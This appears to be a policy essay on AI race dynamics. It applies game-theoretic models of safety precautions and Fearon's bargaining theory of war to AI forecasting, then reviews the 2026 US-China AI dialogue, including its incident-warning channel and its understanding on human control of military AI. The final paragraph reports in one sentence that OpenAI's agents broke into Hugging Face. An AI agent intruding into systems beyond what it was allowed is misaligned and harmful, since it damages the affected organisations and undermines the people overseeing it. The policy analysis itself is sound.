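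Belief in a decisive advantage raises the risk of disaster by increasing enmity, e. A government that expects to live reasonably well in second place has a low e, while one that expects to be at the winner's mercy has an e near 1. In the no-information version of the model, with μ at 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent, even though the technology is the same.

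The model leaves out most of what states do. Its teams can't negotiate, inspect each other's work or share a discovery that makes AI safer. They also choose their precautions only once.

### Bargaining with better forecasts

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war leaves them with less to divide. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. If the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 50 from a war and the second can expect 30. Any agreement that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

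Two states may fail to find a settlement they both prefer to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the disputed territory's value by fighting. If the first state thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 65 per cent of that value. If the second thinks the first has only a 50 per cent chance, it will offer at most 60 per cent. A forecast that both believed would let them reach an agreement. AI can now produce forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters for a few dollars, so the two governments could put the same question to a system they had both tested.

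Much of the disagreement between rival states comes from secrets. Each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and, as Fearon points out, has a reason to bluff about them. A forecast based on public information won't account for a hidden weapon, and a state that revealed the weapon to improve the forecast might help its rival counter it. A neutral system like the one Forethought has sketched for negotiations could take in both sides' secrets and give out only a probability, but two hostile governments would first have to trust whoever built it.

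Better forecasts may do nothing to prevent a war if nobody can enforce the states' promises. Suppose two states, evenly matched today, dispute something worth 100, and fighting would lose each of them 10, whoever wins. The second state can expect 40 from a war now. Both know that the first state's AI will give it a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. The first could then expect 80 from a war, so it would leave the second no more than 20. The second therefore does better by attacking now, even though the two agree on every number. The first could avoid this by binding itself to share its gains or by slowing its AI development in a way the second could verify.

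If the same forecast had shown the first state's chances rising only to 55 per cent, the second state would wait, because it could expect about 45 from a later agreement halfway between their limits. So accurate forecasts calm a rival if its fears are exaggerated but alarm it if they are justified. Judging by published figures, AI leads of a few months look too short to be decisive, so more accurate forecasts would probably do more good than harm at present. This could change if a government learned that its rival was secretly much further ahead.

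Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and Fearon's concern different kinds of information, so they don't necessarily lead to opposite recommendations. Telling a rival exactly how close it is to winning can encourage it to take risks, but explaining how to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour, or reporting an accident that has just happened, reveals much less about who is ahead.

### Where American and Chinese talks stand

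The United States and China have begun with this second kind of information. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and in September 2026 they held a first dialogue on it within their regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's later state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

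The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese one calls them the AI Dialogue. Neither text commits either country to build less AI or to build it more slowly. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

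On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

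Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That wording is broader and commits his army to less. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would cover many more operations if it held.

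Human control of military AI is also much harder to define. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. A general who approves 2,000 targets in an afternoon without being able to check them keeps a human involved but delegates the judgement as completely as the minister who signed the rationing plan. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither the American nor the Chinese government has explained how the understanding would work. Each would find it very difficult to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the other's targets.

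The United States and China are still competing over AI while they negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

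The United States and China had scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither seems to have published any results by early December. Other contacts between them have increased. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two sets of military talks in November, on crisis communication and on avoiding accidents at sea. It also quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, who said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to change its regime, but still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

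The incident channel would matter most after an attack that no government had ordered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, both companies were American and they resolved it themselves. If American agents broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect from a frightened rival. They would need to be able to reach someone in Washington and have a reason to believe what that person told them.
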